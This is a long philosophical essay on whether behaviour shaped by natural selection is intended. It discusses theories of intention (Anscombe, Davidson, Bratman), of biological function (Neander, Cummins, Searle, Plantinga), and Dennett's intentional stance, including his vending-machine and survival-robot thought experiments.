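# Intention and Adaptive Function: Can Behaviour Shaped by Natural Selection Intend Anything?

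## What it means to intend something and what it means to have a function

Some behaviour looks aimed at a result that the person would deny intending. A man loses his temper after several calm requests have failed, and his shouting gets him what he asked for. If a friend later asks whether he shouted to get his way, he may sincerely say that he didn't and was simply angry. Natural selection may still have favoured anger because of what it gets people. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether anyone or anything intends the result in a case like this.

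Part of the disagreement comes from sentences that can carry more than one claim. Take a cat that arches its back and raises its fur at a strange dog. "It is meant to frighten the dog" could mean any of these:

- Selection favoured the display because it frightens. This is a claim about the cat's ancestors: those that did it fared better because other animals backed off, and so the display spread.
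- Some state inside the cat is about frightening, roughly as thirst is about drinking. This is a claim about what goes on in the cat now, and it leaves open whether the cat as a whole has any purpose.
- The cat intends to frighten the dog. It arches its back in order to scare, as a man might put on a mask before jumping out from behind a door.

A behaviour can be selected for an effect that the person doing it does not intend. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the eye-blink reflex as an adaptation for protecting the eye, meaning that it exists because it protected the eyes of ancestral organisms. Someone who blinks at a puff of air need not be trying to protect anything. The man in the mask is the opposite case, since he certainly intends to frighten but there were no masks for selection to act on. The angry man denies only that he intended to get his way. His denial,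 however honest, is no evidence about what shouting did for his ancestors, because he cannot learn that by looking into his own mind.

### Intention

The word "intention" is applied to statements about what one will do ("I am going to write to her"), to actions done intentionally rather than by accident, and to the further aim with which someone acts. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe counts an action as intentional if one can sensibly ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason for acting. "No particular reason" still counts as an answer, but "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. One action has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. A man can therefore intentionally shout at his brother without intentionally wearing him down, if he does not know he is doing so.

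Anscombe also had a test for the aim with which someone acts. A man who does one thing so that another will follow cannot keep that intention if he grants that the second won't follow. An angry man who keeps shouting after admitting that it will get him nowhere is therefore not shouting to get his way. If asked why he is shouting, he will more likely mention the insult that angered him. Anscombe counted revenge among such backward-looking motives and distinguished them from intentions for the future. She treated "intentional" as marking a way of describing events, and on that basis she discussed intention in animals, even though they cannot answer "Why?"

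The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose opening essay dates from 1963, that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not have done it for that reason. For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch, for example, because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on. If he also alerts a prowler, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action under two descriptions, and his reason explains it only as flipping the switch.

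Davidson's point applies well to temper. A man might want his way, know that shouting usually gets it, and shout, yet have shouted only because he was furious. He shouted to get his way only if that desire and that belief caused the shouting. People can be wrong about the causes of their own actions, so on Davidson's theory a sincere denial seems to be good evidence but not proof. For Anscombe, if the man did not know he was trying to get his way, his action was not intentional, at least under that description. Much of the later argument about unconscious aims depends on this difference.

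In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) began with intentions about the future. People settle in advance on what they will do and use these plans to fit their activities together. Intentions are typically parts of such plans, and no bundle of desires and beliefs amounts to an intention. For example, a man who knows he can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Bratman then imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, on machines linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player knows this, tries for each, and hits one intentionally. If that required him to have intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and so have held two intentions that he knew he could not fulfil together. Since trying for both was perfectly sensible, Bratman concluded that a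 person can do something intentionally without intending exactly that thing. An outburst could then be intentional in some respect without being part of a plan for getting one's way.

Davidson had expected intending to be easy to explain, but he later came to regard it as the basic notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the orthodox approach now is to treat intention as a mental state and to explain intentional action in terms of that state, though philosophers who follow Anscombe resist this.

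Intentionality is a much wider notion than intention, though the two are often confused because the words are so similar. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, revived the term to describe the way mental states are about things. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, fears and memories. Saying that some state inside the cat is about frightening therefore attributes intentionality to that state, but leaves open whether the cat intends anything.

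### Function

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but in the biological sense only pumping is their function. Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, explained the difference by history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces her definition as an influential one. Roughly, the proper function of an item in an organism is to do whatever earlier items of the same type did that added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, counting the help they gave to relatives) and thereby led natural selection to favour the genotype that the item expresses. The pumping of ancestral hearts meets both conditions, and the noise meets neither.

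On this definition, a trait's function also explains why the trait exists, which can look like an effect causing its own cause. Garson illustrates the puzzle with zebra stripes, which, on the leading theory, deter biting flies. Today's zebras have stripes because the stripes of earlier zebras kept flies away and those zebras left more offspring, so the effect that explains today's stripes came from earlier ones.

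A damaged heart shows why history matters. A heart that disease has left unable to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what this one can do. A doctor can therefore say that the heart is failing, whereas a stone that does not pump blood is not failing at anything. Ruth Millikan, who developed a similar theory, argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that accounts without history get these cases wrong. Neander likewise held that biology needs a "normative" notion of function, one that sets a standard an actual organ can fail to meet. This standard does not imply approval, so even if the function of shouting is to frighten people, it does not follow that anybody ought to shout.

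One objection to defining function by natural selection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so his claim cannot have been about it. Neander answered that she was analysing the word "function" as present-day biologists use it. Millikan offered a theoretical definition, which identifies what functions are regardless of what speakers have had in mind. Either reply seems good enough here, since nobody supposes that an angry man or a cat has a theory of function.

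A trait's function cannot depend on its whole history of selection. The forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors were selected for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, and Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) therefore tied function to recent selection. This selection need not change the trait, as long as it keeps removing harmful mutations. Likewise, if angry shouting once drove off rivals but has recently survived for some other reason, driving off rivals is no longer its function.

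Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that functions explain how a larger system manages to do something, not why a thing is there. He imagined a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, but that doesn't explain why it is there. On his view, we explain a capacity of a system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts, organised in a certain way, as we explain an assembly line by the job done at each station. A part's function is the capacity it contributes to such an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes.

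Cummins's account makes it easy for an effect to count as a function. The heart's throbbing, for example, contributes to the noise of the circulation, and Cummins had to explain why that should not count. He replied that a functional analysis is worth giving only where the parts are much simpler than the whole, or different in kind, and their organisation matters to the explanation. He accepted that this is a matter of degree. Damaged hearts are a harder problem. Cummins held that whatever has the function of pumping must be able to pump, so a heart that cannot pump does not have that function and cannot be failing to perform it. Some of his sympathisers answer that biology can do without the idea of malfunction, and others that an abnormal organ is merely statistically unusual. Both answers have drawbacks. On the statistical reading, a disease that became common enough would stop being a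 disorder, which is not how doctors use the word.

The two accounts are less opposed than they look. Griffiths proposed that a trait's proper functions are just the Cummins-style functions it has in an explanation of its ancestors' fitness. In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Bekoff also find room in biology for both accounts, though they prefer the historical one for most claims about what behaviour is for. One of their examples is the brown hare that stands upright when a fox approaches, apparently signalling that it has seen the fox. They caution that although scratching at fleas is one function of a dog's paws, we should not call the paws designed for scratching unless selection has modified them for it.

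The choice between the accounts matters for temper. Suppose one man's rages keep a household quiet. On Cummins's account, keeping it quiet may be the rages' function within the household, even if they began last year and selection had nothing to do with it. On Neander's account, it is their function only if shouting had such effects among ancestors and spread because of them. From here on, "adaptive function" means function in Neander's historical sense.

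### How a behaviour comes about and why it evolved

A behaviour can have both a proximate explanation, which concerns how the individual produces it now, and an ultimate explanation, which concerns why ancestors that behaved this way left more descendants. For example, some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water every day. The proximate explanation is that they change depth when the light changes. The ultimate explanation, according to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), is probably that moving with the light kept their ancestors away from predators. Both explanations can be true at once, and neither replaces the other. The philosopher Larry Wright also used the plankton to argue that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the goal of the movement is steady light, but its function is something else that merely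 goes along with light. Okasha accepts this conclusion in outline but corrects Wright's biology.

The immediate target of a behaviour can differ from the benefit that kept it going. Anger might work the same way, triggered by a feeling of having been wronged but kept going because it wins a better bargain. That would explain how the man's denial could be sincere, but it would not show whether anything in him aims at the better bargain.

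Biologists wanted a word for the purposiveness of living things that did not imply a planner. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" to replace "teleology", the older term for explanation by ends, which had come to suggest that evolution itself had a goal. Ernst Mayr adopted the new word for processes that have an endpoint and run on an evolved program, such as the salmon's return to its native stream. He kept "purposive" for the narrower case in which an animal represents a goal and acts to reach it, which he thought common among mammals and birds. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is also programmed but has no goal. He judged whether a system is goal-directed by its behaviour: whether it can reach the same result by different routes, and whether it compensates for disturbances, as the body does in keeping the blood about 90 per cent water.

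Neither test requires a mind. Evolutionary biologists go further in their ordinary talk, explaining that a female rat kills her malformed young because she "knows" they will not survive. Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, a result of our habit of seeing human traits everywhere, or a useful way of thinking about adaptation. The same question applies to the angry man and the cat.

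Accounts of intention and function differ widely. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that organisms carry out evolved behaviour without pursuing the reproductive success that shaped it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats intention as a matter of interpretation, so that an animal has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it will do. Teleosemantic theories, such as Millikan's and Neander's, derive the meaning of inner states from their functions, so a state in the cat could be about frightening because of what such states did for earlier cats. Psychologists who study goal-directed action hold that evolutionary history is not enough, and that the individual itself must represent the result, want it, and act to bring it about. Others allow that a goal can guide someone's behaviour without their awareness, in which case the angry man may be sincere but wrong.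 Some critics doubt that selection ever settles which of a behaviour's several effects is its function.

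## The view that evolved behaviour is carried out, not intended

On this view, nobody intends the result of the angry man's behaviour. His anger has an adaptive function, but his behaviour is only the output of a mechanism that evolved by natural selection, which has no intentions. Some philosophers go further and argue that a function exists only if a mind designed or assigned it, so his anger has causes and effects but no function.

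### Running the mechanism

Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about the past. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), who helped to found evolutionary psychology, applied this to behaviour in *The Past Explains the Present*. They argued that selection makes some designs more common than others over many generations, depending on how well they did on average, so it cannot fit one organism's behaviour to what a particular situation requires. The organism has only a set of mechanisms that respond to cues which used to go along with survival and reproduction. Its behaviour is adaptive only as far as the present resembles the past. For example, a hedgehog that meets a car still rolls into a ball, a response that protects it from predators but not from cars.

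In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), Tooby and Cosmides concluded that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers" rather than as fitness-maximisers. A fitness-maximiser would change its behaviour when the old behaviour no longer increased its fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste. If taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, which does not happen.

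Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses the example of a toaster in *Evolutionary Psychology*, on the website Read the Sequences. The builder of a toaster intends it to make toast, but the toaster itself has no such intention and does not change shape when somebody tries to cram in a whole loaf. Anger has no builder, only a long line of ancestors, some of whom left more children than others, so intention is missing from its origin as well as from the mechanism itself.

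People who hear that anger evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce often object that they aren't trying, even subconsciously, to have children when they get angry at being punched on the nose. Yudkowsky agrees with them. He separates four things that the objectors fail to distinguish: this fit of anger, the brain circuitry that produces such fits, the genes that build the circuitry, and the fact about ancestors that explains why those genes are common. A punch, or a thought about the punch, can cause the fit. Reproduction is part of only the fourth, which is a fact about the angry person's ancestors and not a conscious or subconscious thought.

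Yudkowsky adds that no human brain represented the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. This proves less than it seems to, because people wanted children long before anyone had the concept. He makes a better argument with a story about a man and a woman who meet in a bar, go to a hotel and use contraception. Neither wants a child, but each finds the other attractive because of cues that were once associated with fertility or high status.

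He also explains why people so often confuse human purposes with evolved functions. People are slow to name the ink colour of the word "blue" when it is printed in another colour, because its meaning interferes, but they have no such trouble with "wind". A toaster is like "wind" because nobody thinks it has purposes of its own that could be confused with its builder's. Human beings have both purposes and evolved functions, so keeping the two apart takes some effort.

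The word "execute" can make the argument look stronger than it is. A chess program pursues a win by executing instructions, so running a mechanism is compatible with pursuing a goal. We can rule out fitness as the man's goal because nothing in his head represents it and his behaviour doesn't change when the old cues stop predicting fitness. Neither reason rules out more immediate goals, such as getting his brother to give in. Yudkowsky allows for these. He thinks a human brain is also a mind with its own goals and plans, and that even a subconscious goal must exist physically in the brain. He suggests that Stalin may have believed himself an altruist, but that something in Stalin's brain probably registered gains and losses of power and made the gains pleasant, or power could not have corrupted him.

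By that standard, the angry man could have a purpose of his own if something in his brain registers whether his brother is backing down and keeps him shouting until his brother does. Psychologists have devised tests for more immediate goals like this in animals. The adaptation-executer argument can't replace those tests, and it leaves largely open whether the cat has such goals. Yudkowsky writes that a bee and a human are both designs but that only the human is a designer. He doesn't say whether other animals are designers, including cats, which are not much like bees.

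### Whether a function needs a mind

Tooby, Cosmides and Yudkowsky assume that anger has a function, but the philosopher John Searle denied that anything in nature has a function on its own. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he distinguished features that things have regardless of anyone's attitudes, such as mass, from features they have only relative to observers and users, such as being a screwdriver, which depends on people making or using the object as one. He put functions in the second group. In his view, hearts pump blood and so help to keep animals alive whatever anyone thinks, but calling pumping the heart's *function* adds a value that we hold, namely survival. If we thought that the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, he argued, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

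Searle thought that historical accounts of function, such as Millikan's, missed what we ordinarily mean by "function". He argued that on such an account the function of colds would be to spread cold germs, since colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't. He also thought that an account that mentions only causes cannot explain why we call some hearts diseased, or better than others.

The example of the cold doesn't seem very damaging. The virus is what gets copied, so it is reasonable to say that some part of the virus, and nothing in the sick person, has the function of making people sneeze. The complaint about standards is more serious. Millikan and Neander want only a standard based on what ancestral hearts did, while Searle thought that there are only causes, and no functions, unless somebody holds a value. He didn't object to Millikan's definition as a new technical term.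 Since the two sides agree about the causes, much of the remaining dispute is about the word "function".

Searle's position does not support the idea that the angry man has no aims. He regarded mental states, like mass, as features of the world in their own right, though he counted an unconscious state as mental only if it could become conscious. On his view, the man's intentions, if he has any, exist in their own right, while the function of his anger does not.

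Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, agreed that functions depend on a mind but thought that the mind was God's. Graham sets out Plantinga's argument in *Intelligent Design and Selective History*. We rightly say that organs, like artefacts, have functions and can malfunction. No account without a designer can explain this, but an account with one easily can, because an organ works properly when it works as its designer intended. So anyone who thinks that hearts really have functions has a powerful reason to believe in God. If Plantinga was right, there may be an intention behind the man's shouting, but it would be God's rather than the man's.

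The argument depends on the claim that no account of function works without a designer. To support this claim, Plantinga imagined a Hitler-like dictator whose scientists give some members of a persecuted group a mutation. Those who inherit it see little except a uniform green, and opening their eyes hurts. The dictator's men kill members who lack the mutation before they can have children. Some generations later, people have these eyes because such eyes helped their ancestors survive. The historical account then seems to imply that the function of these eyes is to cause pain and a green blur, which Plantinga thought plainly wrong.

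Graham replies that the example causes the same trouble for Plantinga. Plantinga held that someone who rewires a refrigerator as a food warmer gives it a new purpose, so that it works badly by the old plan and properly by the new one. The dictator's scientists have redesigned the eyes in the same way. Graham then changes the example so that a burst of radiation causes the mutation instead of the scientists. The first children's eyes still malfunction, because earlier selection favoured eyes for seeing. But he suggests that if a designer can later give a thing a new purpose, selection could too. This seems right, though it implies that, after enough generations, hurting could become a function of these eyes. Calling it a biological function would not imply approval.

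Plantinga also argued that "function" gets its meaning from clear cases, and that these are all artefacts. One of Wunder's replies in *Anti-naturalism and proper function* (2008) is a dilemma, as exapologist (2010) reports in *Notes on Tyler Wunder's "Anti-Naturalism and Proper Function"*. If organs are clear cases of things with functions, then the clear cases are not all artefacts. If organs are not clear cases, it is doubtful that we need the word "function" for them at all. We could call hearts healthy or diseased instead, terms we don't use for artefacts such as cars.

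Not all of Plantinga's remarks fit the claim that functions require a designer. In *Why We Need Proper Function* (1993), he considered a being that came together by pure chance. He doubted that such a being was possible, but suggested that if it was, it might equally well come with a design plan and be able to fall ill.

### Organisms as if they were agents

Biologists who think that nobody intends evolved behaviour still write that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold. Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, calls this "agential thinking", a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He distinguishes two kinds. One treats the products of selection as agents, so that a cactus has the goal of surviving and its spines are part of its strategy. The other treats natural selection as an agent, as Dennett does when he talks of Mother Nature. Okasha would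 give up the second kind, because it encourages people to think that evolution heads towards ever fitter and finally perfect organisms.

He accepts talk of organisms as agents only if they have what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that their traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. He requires this because functions belong to individual traits, whereas wanting and trying are done by the whole organism. Most organisms come close enough to meeting this condition because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes.

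Some traits do not benefit the organism that has them. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, certain males carry an X chromosome whose genes kill the sperm that bear a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than others, and the trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome and not the fly. In another of Okasha's cases, an ant with a liver fluke in its body climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so a biologist could not explain the climb by asking what the ant was trying to achieve.

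Okasha thinks that when an organism's traits do work together, the "as if" captures a real pattern that we miss if we list the traits' functions separately. Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that we can use this condition to decide which organisms to treat as agents. If every trait had to serve the organism's fitness, hardly any organism would qualify. If we allow some disunity, as we do in people, we could say that a plant whose mitochondrial genes make it male-sterile has decided to tolerate them. We could then no longer use the condition to decide when to stop treating the plant as an agent.

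Godfrey-Smith is more worried than either of them about the agential view, which he calls "something of a trap" in passages that Veit (2021) quotes in *Agential thinking*. He thinks it helps in some contexts, but that once people start thinking of little agents with agendas, even as a metaphor, they find it hard to stop. He borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of explaining every evolutionary outcome by reasons and plots. Veit supports him with a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger square. The viewers attributed goals and intentions to the shapes.

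Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking. Veit's main example is Paul Rainey's work on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The cells normally float separately in a broth. Mutants that make glue stay stuck to their offspring and form a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Then other mutants appear in the mat that get the oxygen without making glue. Biologists call these "cheats", and they multiply until the mat collapses. Rainey and a colleague suggested that the cheats could also rescue the mat by leaving it and founding new mats. When Rainey's group compared two life cycles in the laboratory, the one that used cheats gave the groups higher fitness than the one that purged them.

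Veit thinks Rainey's idea looks almost obvious in hindsight and that the word "cheat" had made it hard to see. He admits that the mistake may have been calling these cells cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents in general. This is hard to rule out, because we can easily put Rainey's idea in agential terms too, by saying that the mat uses the loose cells to reproduce.

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner defends agential thinking because it helps biologists make predictions. Gardner (2019) points out in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that all models contain falsehoods, and that ecologists sometimes find it convenient to treat the size of a rabbit population as a complex number. Biologists often predict a trait by working out which variant would be best, and "best" makes sense only relative to an agent's goal. They need not believe that any real trait is the best possible.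 Gardner also observes that people quickly solve some logical problems that would otherwise stump them when the problems are about agents with goals. Veit answers that a tool can be useful in places and still do more harm than good. But he has only two detailed examples of harm, both from bacteria, which is weak evidence against a method that Gardner calls hugely successful.

Gardner and Veit are not arguing about the minds of animals. Treating an organism as if it were an agent leaves open whether it is one, according to *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha. A biologist may explain that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. This is an ultimate explanation in the form of a metaphor, and Okasha thinks the bee, with its simple nervous system and rigid behaviour, does not literally want anything. Saying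 that a cat wants to frighten a dog could be both a metaphor about the cat's ancestors and literally true of the cat.

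## The view that intention is a matter of interpretation

Okasha thinks there is a literal truth about whether the cat wants to frighten the dog, however useful it may be to talk as if it did. Daniel Dennett thought usefulness and literal truth were much more closely connected. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that an animal really has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them lets us reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour. He later argued that claims about evolved functions also depend on interpretation.

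### Three ways of predicting

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if the clock has been filled with liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

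When we take the *intentional stance* toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, we predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would eventually lose it a rook. Dennett applied the strategy even to clams and to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

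One worry is that we can interpret anything this way. Dennett raised it himself, with the example of the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. We already knew that, though, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often lets us make predictions that we couldn't practically make otherwise.

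That answer seems to make belief depend on our ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the positions of particles. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so it seems that from their point of view we would have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and voice, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. Someone who saw only the particles would not see what these movements have in common. How well the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though we choose whether to adopt it.

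Dennett thought that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous, and that there is no particular point at which real belief begins. A simple thermostat has almost nothing we could call a belief about heat, because the same device, connected to different equipment, could control the speed of a train. Suppose engineers let it recognise shivering people, reason about the weather in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel. The more abilities they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the better our grounds for saying that its inner states are about the temperature of the room.

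Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with much of this but wanted a rule to exclude thermostats. He proposed that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one stimulus produces one movement, and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might run, climb, swim or dig, prompted by various sights and smells. These episodes share only that food was available and the animal did something likely to get it, so we cannot describe the pattern without the idea of getting food.

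Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that this doesn't give a sharp boundary either, since where one theorist sees an animal seeking food, another may see a long list of separate reflexes. That is true, but Bennett had already accepted that his condition is a matter of degree, and we can still use it to judge particular cases. If the angry man also sulks, flatters and slams doors, and these have in common only that they tend to get him his way, we have some reason to say that he wants it. We have much less reason to say so if he shouts whenever somebody insults him, whatever is at stake.

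Dennett wrote that when people seem to be deceiving themselves, the intentional stance may not make clear what they believe and want, and that there is then no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. So if "he wants his way" and "he is merely furious" predict the man's behaviour equally well, neither his sincere denial nor a scan of his brain would necessarily settle which is true.

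### The vending machine and the robot

The words on a shopping list are about milk only because someone uses them that way. Philosophers say that such things have *derived* intentionality. Many of them think that thoughts have *original* intentionality, because a thought about milk doesn't need anyone to give it its meaning. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, denied that human beings have original intentionality.

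Dennett began with a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a physical state, Q, which we might say means "quarter received". A good enough metal slug will also put the machine into Q, and we call that a mistake. But nothing inside the machine makes it a mistake. The same mechanism could serve as a detector of quarters or slugs, and it is a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want quarters.

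Suppose somebody moves the machine to Panama. Standard machines could not tell Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it goes into the same state for the same coins as before. But a US quarter is now a slug, and going into that state for a quarter-balboa, which was an error in the United States, is now correct.

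According to Dennett, whether the machine is right the first time it accepts a quarter-balboa depends on why it is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function and it is right, even if a counter inside it still records ten years of service in the United States. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody sees that the machine is useful and puts it to use.

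Dennett's opponents, who included Searle and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, could accept all of this about a vending machine, because it is only a tool, but they thought that people were different. Suppose we take a man called Jones, without his knowing, to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist can tell the two apart. When Jones sees a schmorse through the window, he could be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents held that there must be a fact about which of these he thinks, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett held that there are only facts of the kind that settled the question in Panama, and that sometimes these don't settle it.

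Bennett objected that the machine is a poor model for an animal. Its owners' wishes can change at any time, but an animal's evolutionary past can't, so no animal's states could switch their meaning halfway through its life in this way. He also thought that the machine was too simple for the idea of error to matter, and that we can say it makes no errors without denying that animals make them. Dennett replied that he had deliberately chosen a very simple device so that everyone would agree there was no deep fact about its errors. He then challenged his opponents to say what feature of a more complicated system would create such a fact.

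To make it harder for them, he described a much more complicated machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could install it in one good spot, like a plant, but then it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

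You will be asleep, so the robot has to find energy, spot dangers and make its own plans. Other people may have built similar robots, which will compete with yours for supplies, so it needs to judge when an alliance is worthwhile. It will form goals you never thought of. Some may take a century, and some may be bad for you, since another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission. It can report on its own inner states and say what it takes them to mean. Yet anyone who holds that artefacts can have only derived intentionality has to say that the robot merely seems to plan and decide.

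Dennett then pointed out that our own story is nearly the same. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as "survival machines" for genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot respond quickly or intelligently to what is happening around them. Our bodies and brains exist because bodies and brains like them got our ancestors' genes into the next generation. Like the robot, we can ignore this and choose other goals. If the robot's intentionality is only derived, ours seems to be too.

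Someone could avoid this conclusion by saying that the robot has original intentionality. Dretske partly agreed, holding that a new machine couldn't have it but might acquire it by learning. Following Fodor, Dennett replied that any line between the time when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken would be arbitrary. He added that if trial and error during one lifetime can give an inner state a meaning, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. The second reply seems better, since Dretske needs a reason why the length of the process should matter.

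Dennett concluded that our intentionality is real but derived, like that of robots, books and maps. The meaning of a shopping list, whether in someone's head or on paper, depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes, and that scheme comes from natural selection. He thought that if anything has original intentionality, it is selection itself. It follows that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, just as nothing inside the vending machine could reveal that its function had changed. Dennett also concluded that when the evidence supports several accounts of what something is for, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. The panda's "thumb", for example, is a wrist bone that came to serve as a thumb. He thought that it was no more really a wrist bone than really a thumb, though we do well to treat it as a thumb.

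### Reasons that nobody has thought of

Soon after it hatches, a common cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* describes the hatchling as naked and blind, though Dennett wrote that it looks around for the eggs. Eviction removes nestmates that would have competed with the chick, but there is no sign that the chick has any idea of this. Dennett called such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why the behaviour exists, although neither the chick nor anything else has represented it.

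He did not think anyone seriously doubts the reason for the cuckoo's behaviour, but he thought we still need to investigate *how far* the reason is the chick's own. He put the chick at one extreme and, at the other, a cold-blooded murderer who knows just what he is doing and why. He saw many cases in between, and thought Dretske was wrong to look for a sharp line. The angry man probably belongs somewhere in the middle. He may notice that people give way when he shouts, and care about it, without having any idea that this helped his ancestors.

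Selection can favour something for a reason even if nothing represents the reason. Suppose that some cuckoo hatchlings once pushed out whatever lay beside them and others didn't. The first kind had their foster parents to themselves, more of them survived, and the behaviour became common. Nobody compared the two kinds, but the removal of rivals is still the reason one of them spread. In the same way, Dennett wrote, selection "chose" hearts because they circulate blood and not because of the rhythm of their beating. The process looks intelligent because we see only the designs that succeeded. All the stupid ones may have occurred as well, but they disappeared.

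Dennett also argued that selection's "choices" share a logical feature with thoughts. When we report what someone thinks, we can't always replace one name with another name for the same thing. King George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was, but the king wasn't wondering whether Scott was Scott. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg pointed out that biologists' talk about molecules lacks this feature. Some enzymes remove wrong amino acids while a cell is making proteins, so that only about one error in 3,000 gets through, but the enzymes do not recognise what they remove *as* errors. Dennett agreed, but said that selection favoured the enzymes precisely because what they removed were errors. If we describe the removed amino acids only by their chemistry, we leave out the reason the enzymes exist.

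In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse summarises a 2014 paper in which Dennett still held that organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent them. The New Savanna blog post *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015) objects that these reasons, which Dennett called free-floating rationales, are redundant because they add nothing to the pattern of events and make nothing easier to predict. Dennett accepted that we could describe selection without such language, but thought that the description would be very clumsy and would miss patterns that let us say what would have happened in other circumstances. This justifies talking about reasons, but it doesn't show that a rationale is anything over and above the history of selection, and Dennett hardly needed it to be. The post itself quotes a passage in which he says that if neither a bird nor its ancestors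 recognised the reason for its behaviour, then Mother Nature did, by which he meant nobody.

### Whether selection can stand in for a designer

If nobody recognised the reason, it is odd to say that our thoughts get their meaning from selection. Dennett himself asked, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He replied that biologists already rely on selection's having reasons. Anyone who says that eyes are for seeing implies that selection favoured eyes because they see, and he thought that the only stable alternative to accepting this was to give up talk of function. He also argued that meaning could never have begun if all of it came from earlier meaning. The series has to start with something that has no representations, and selection is a good candidate.

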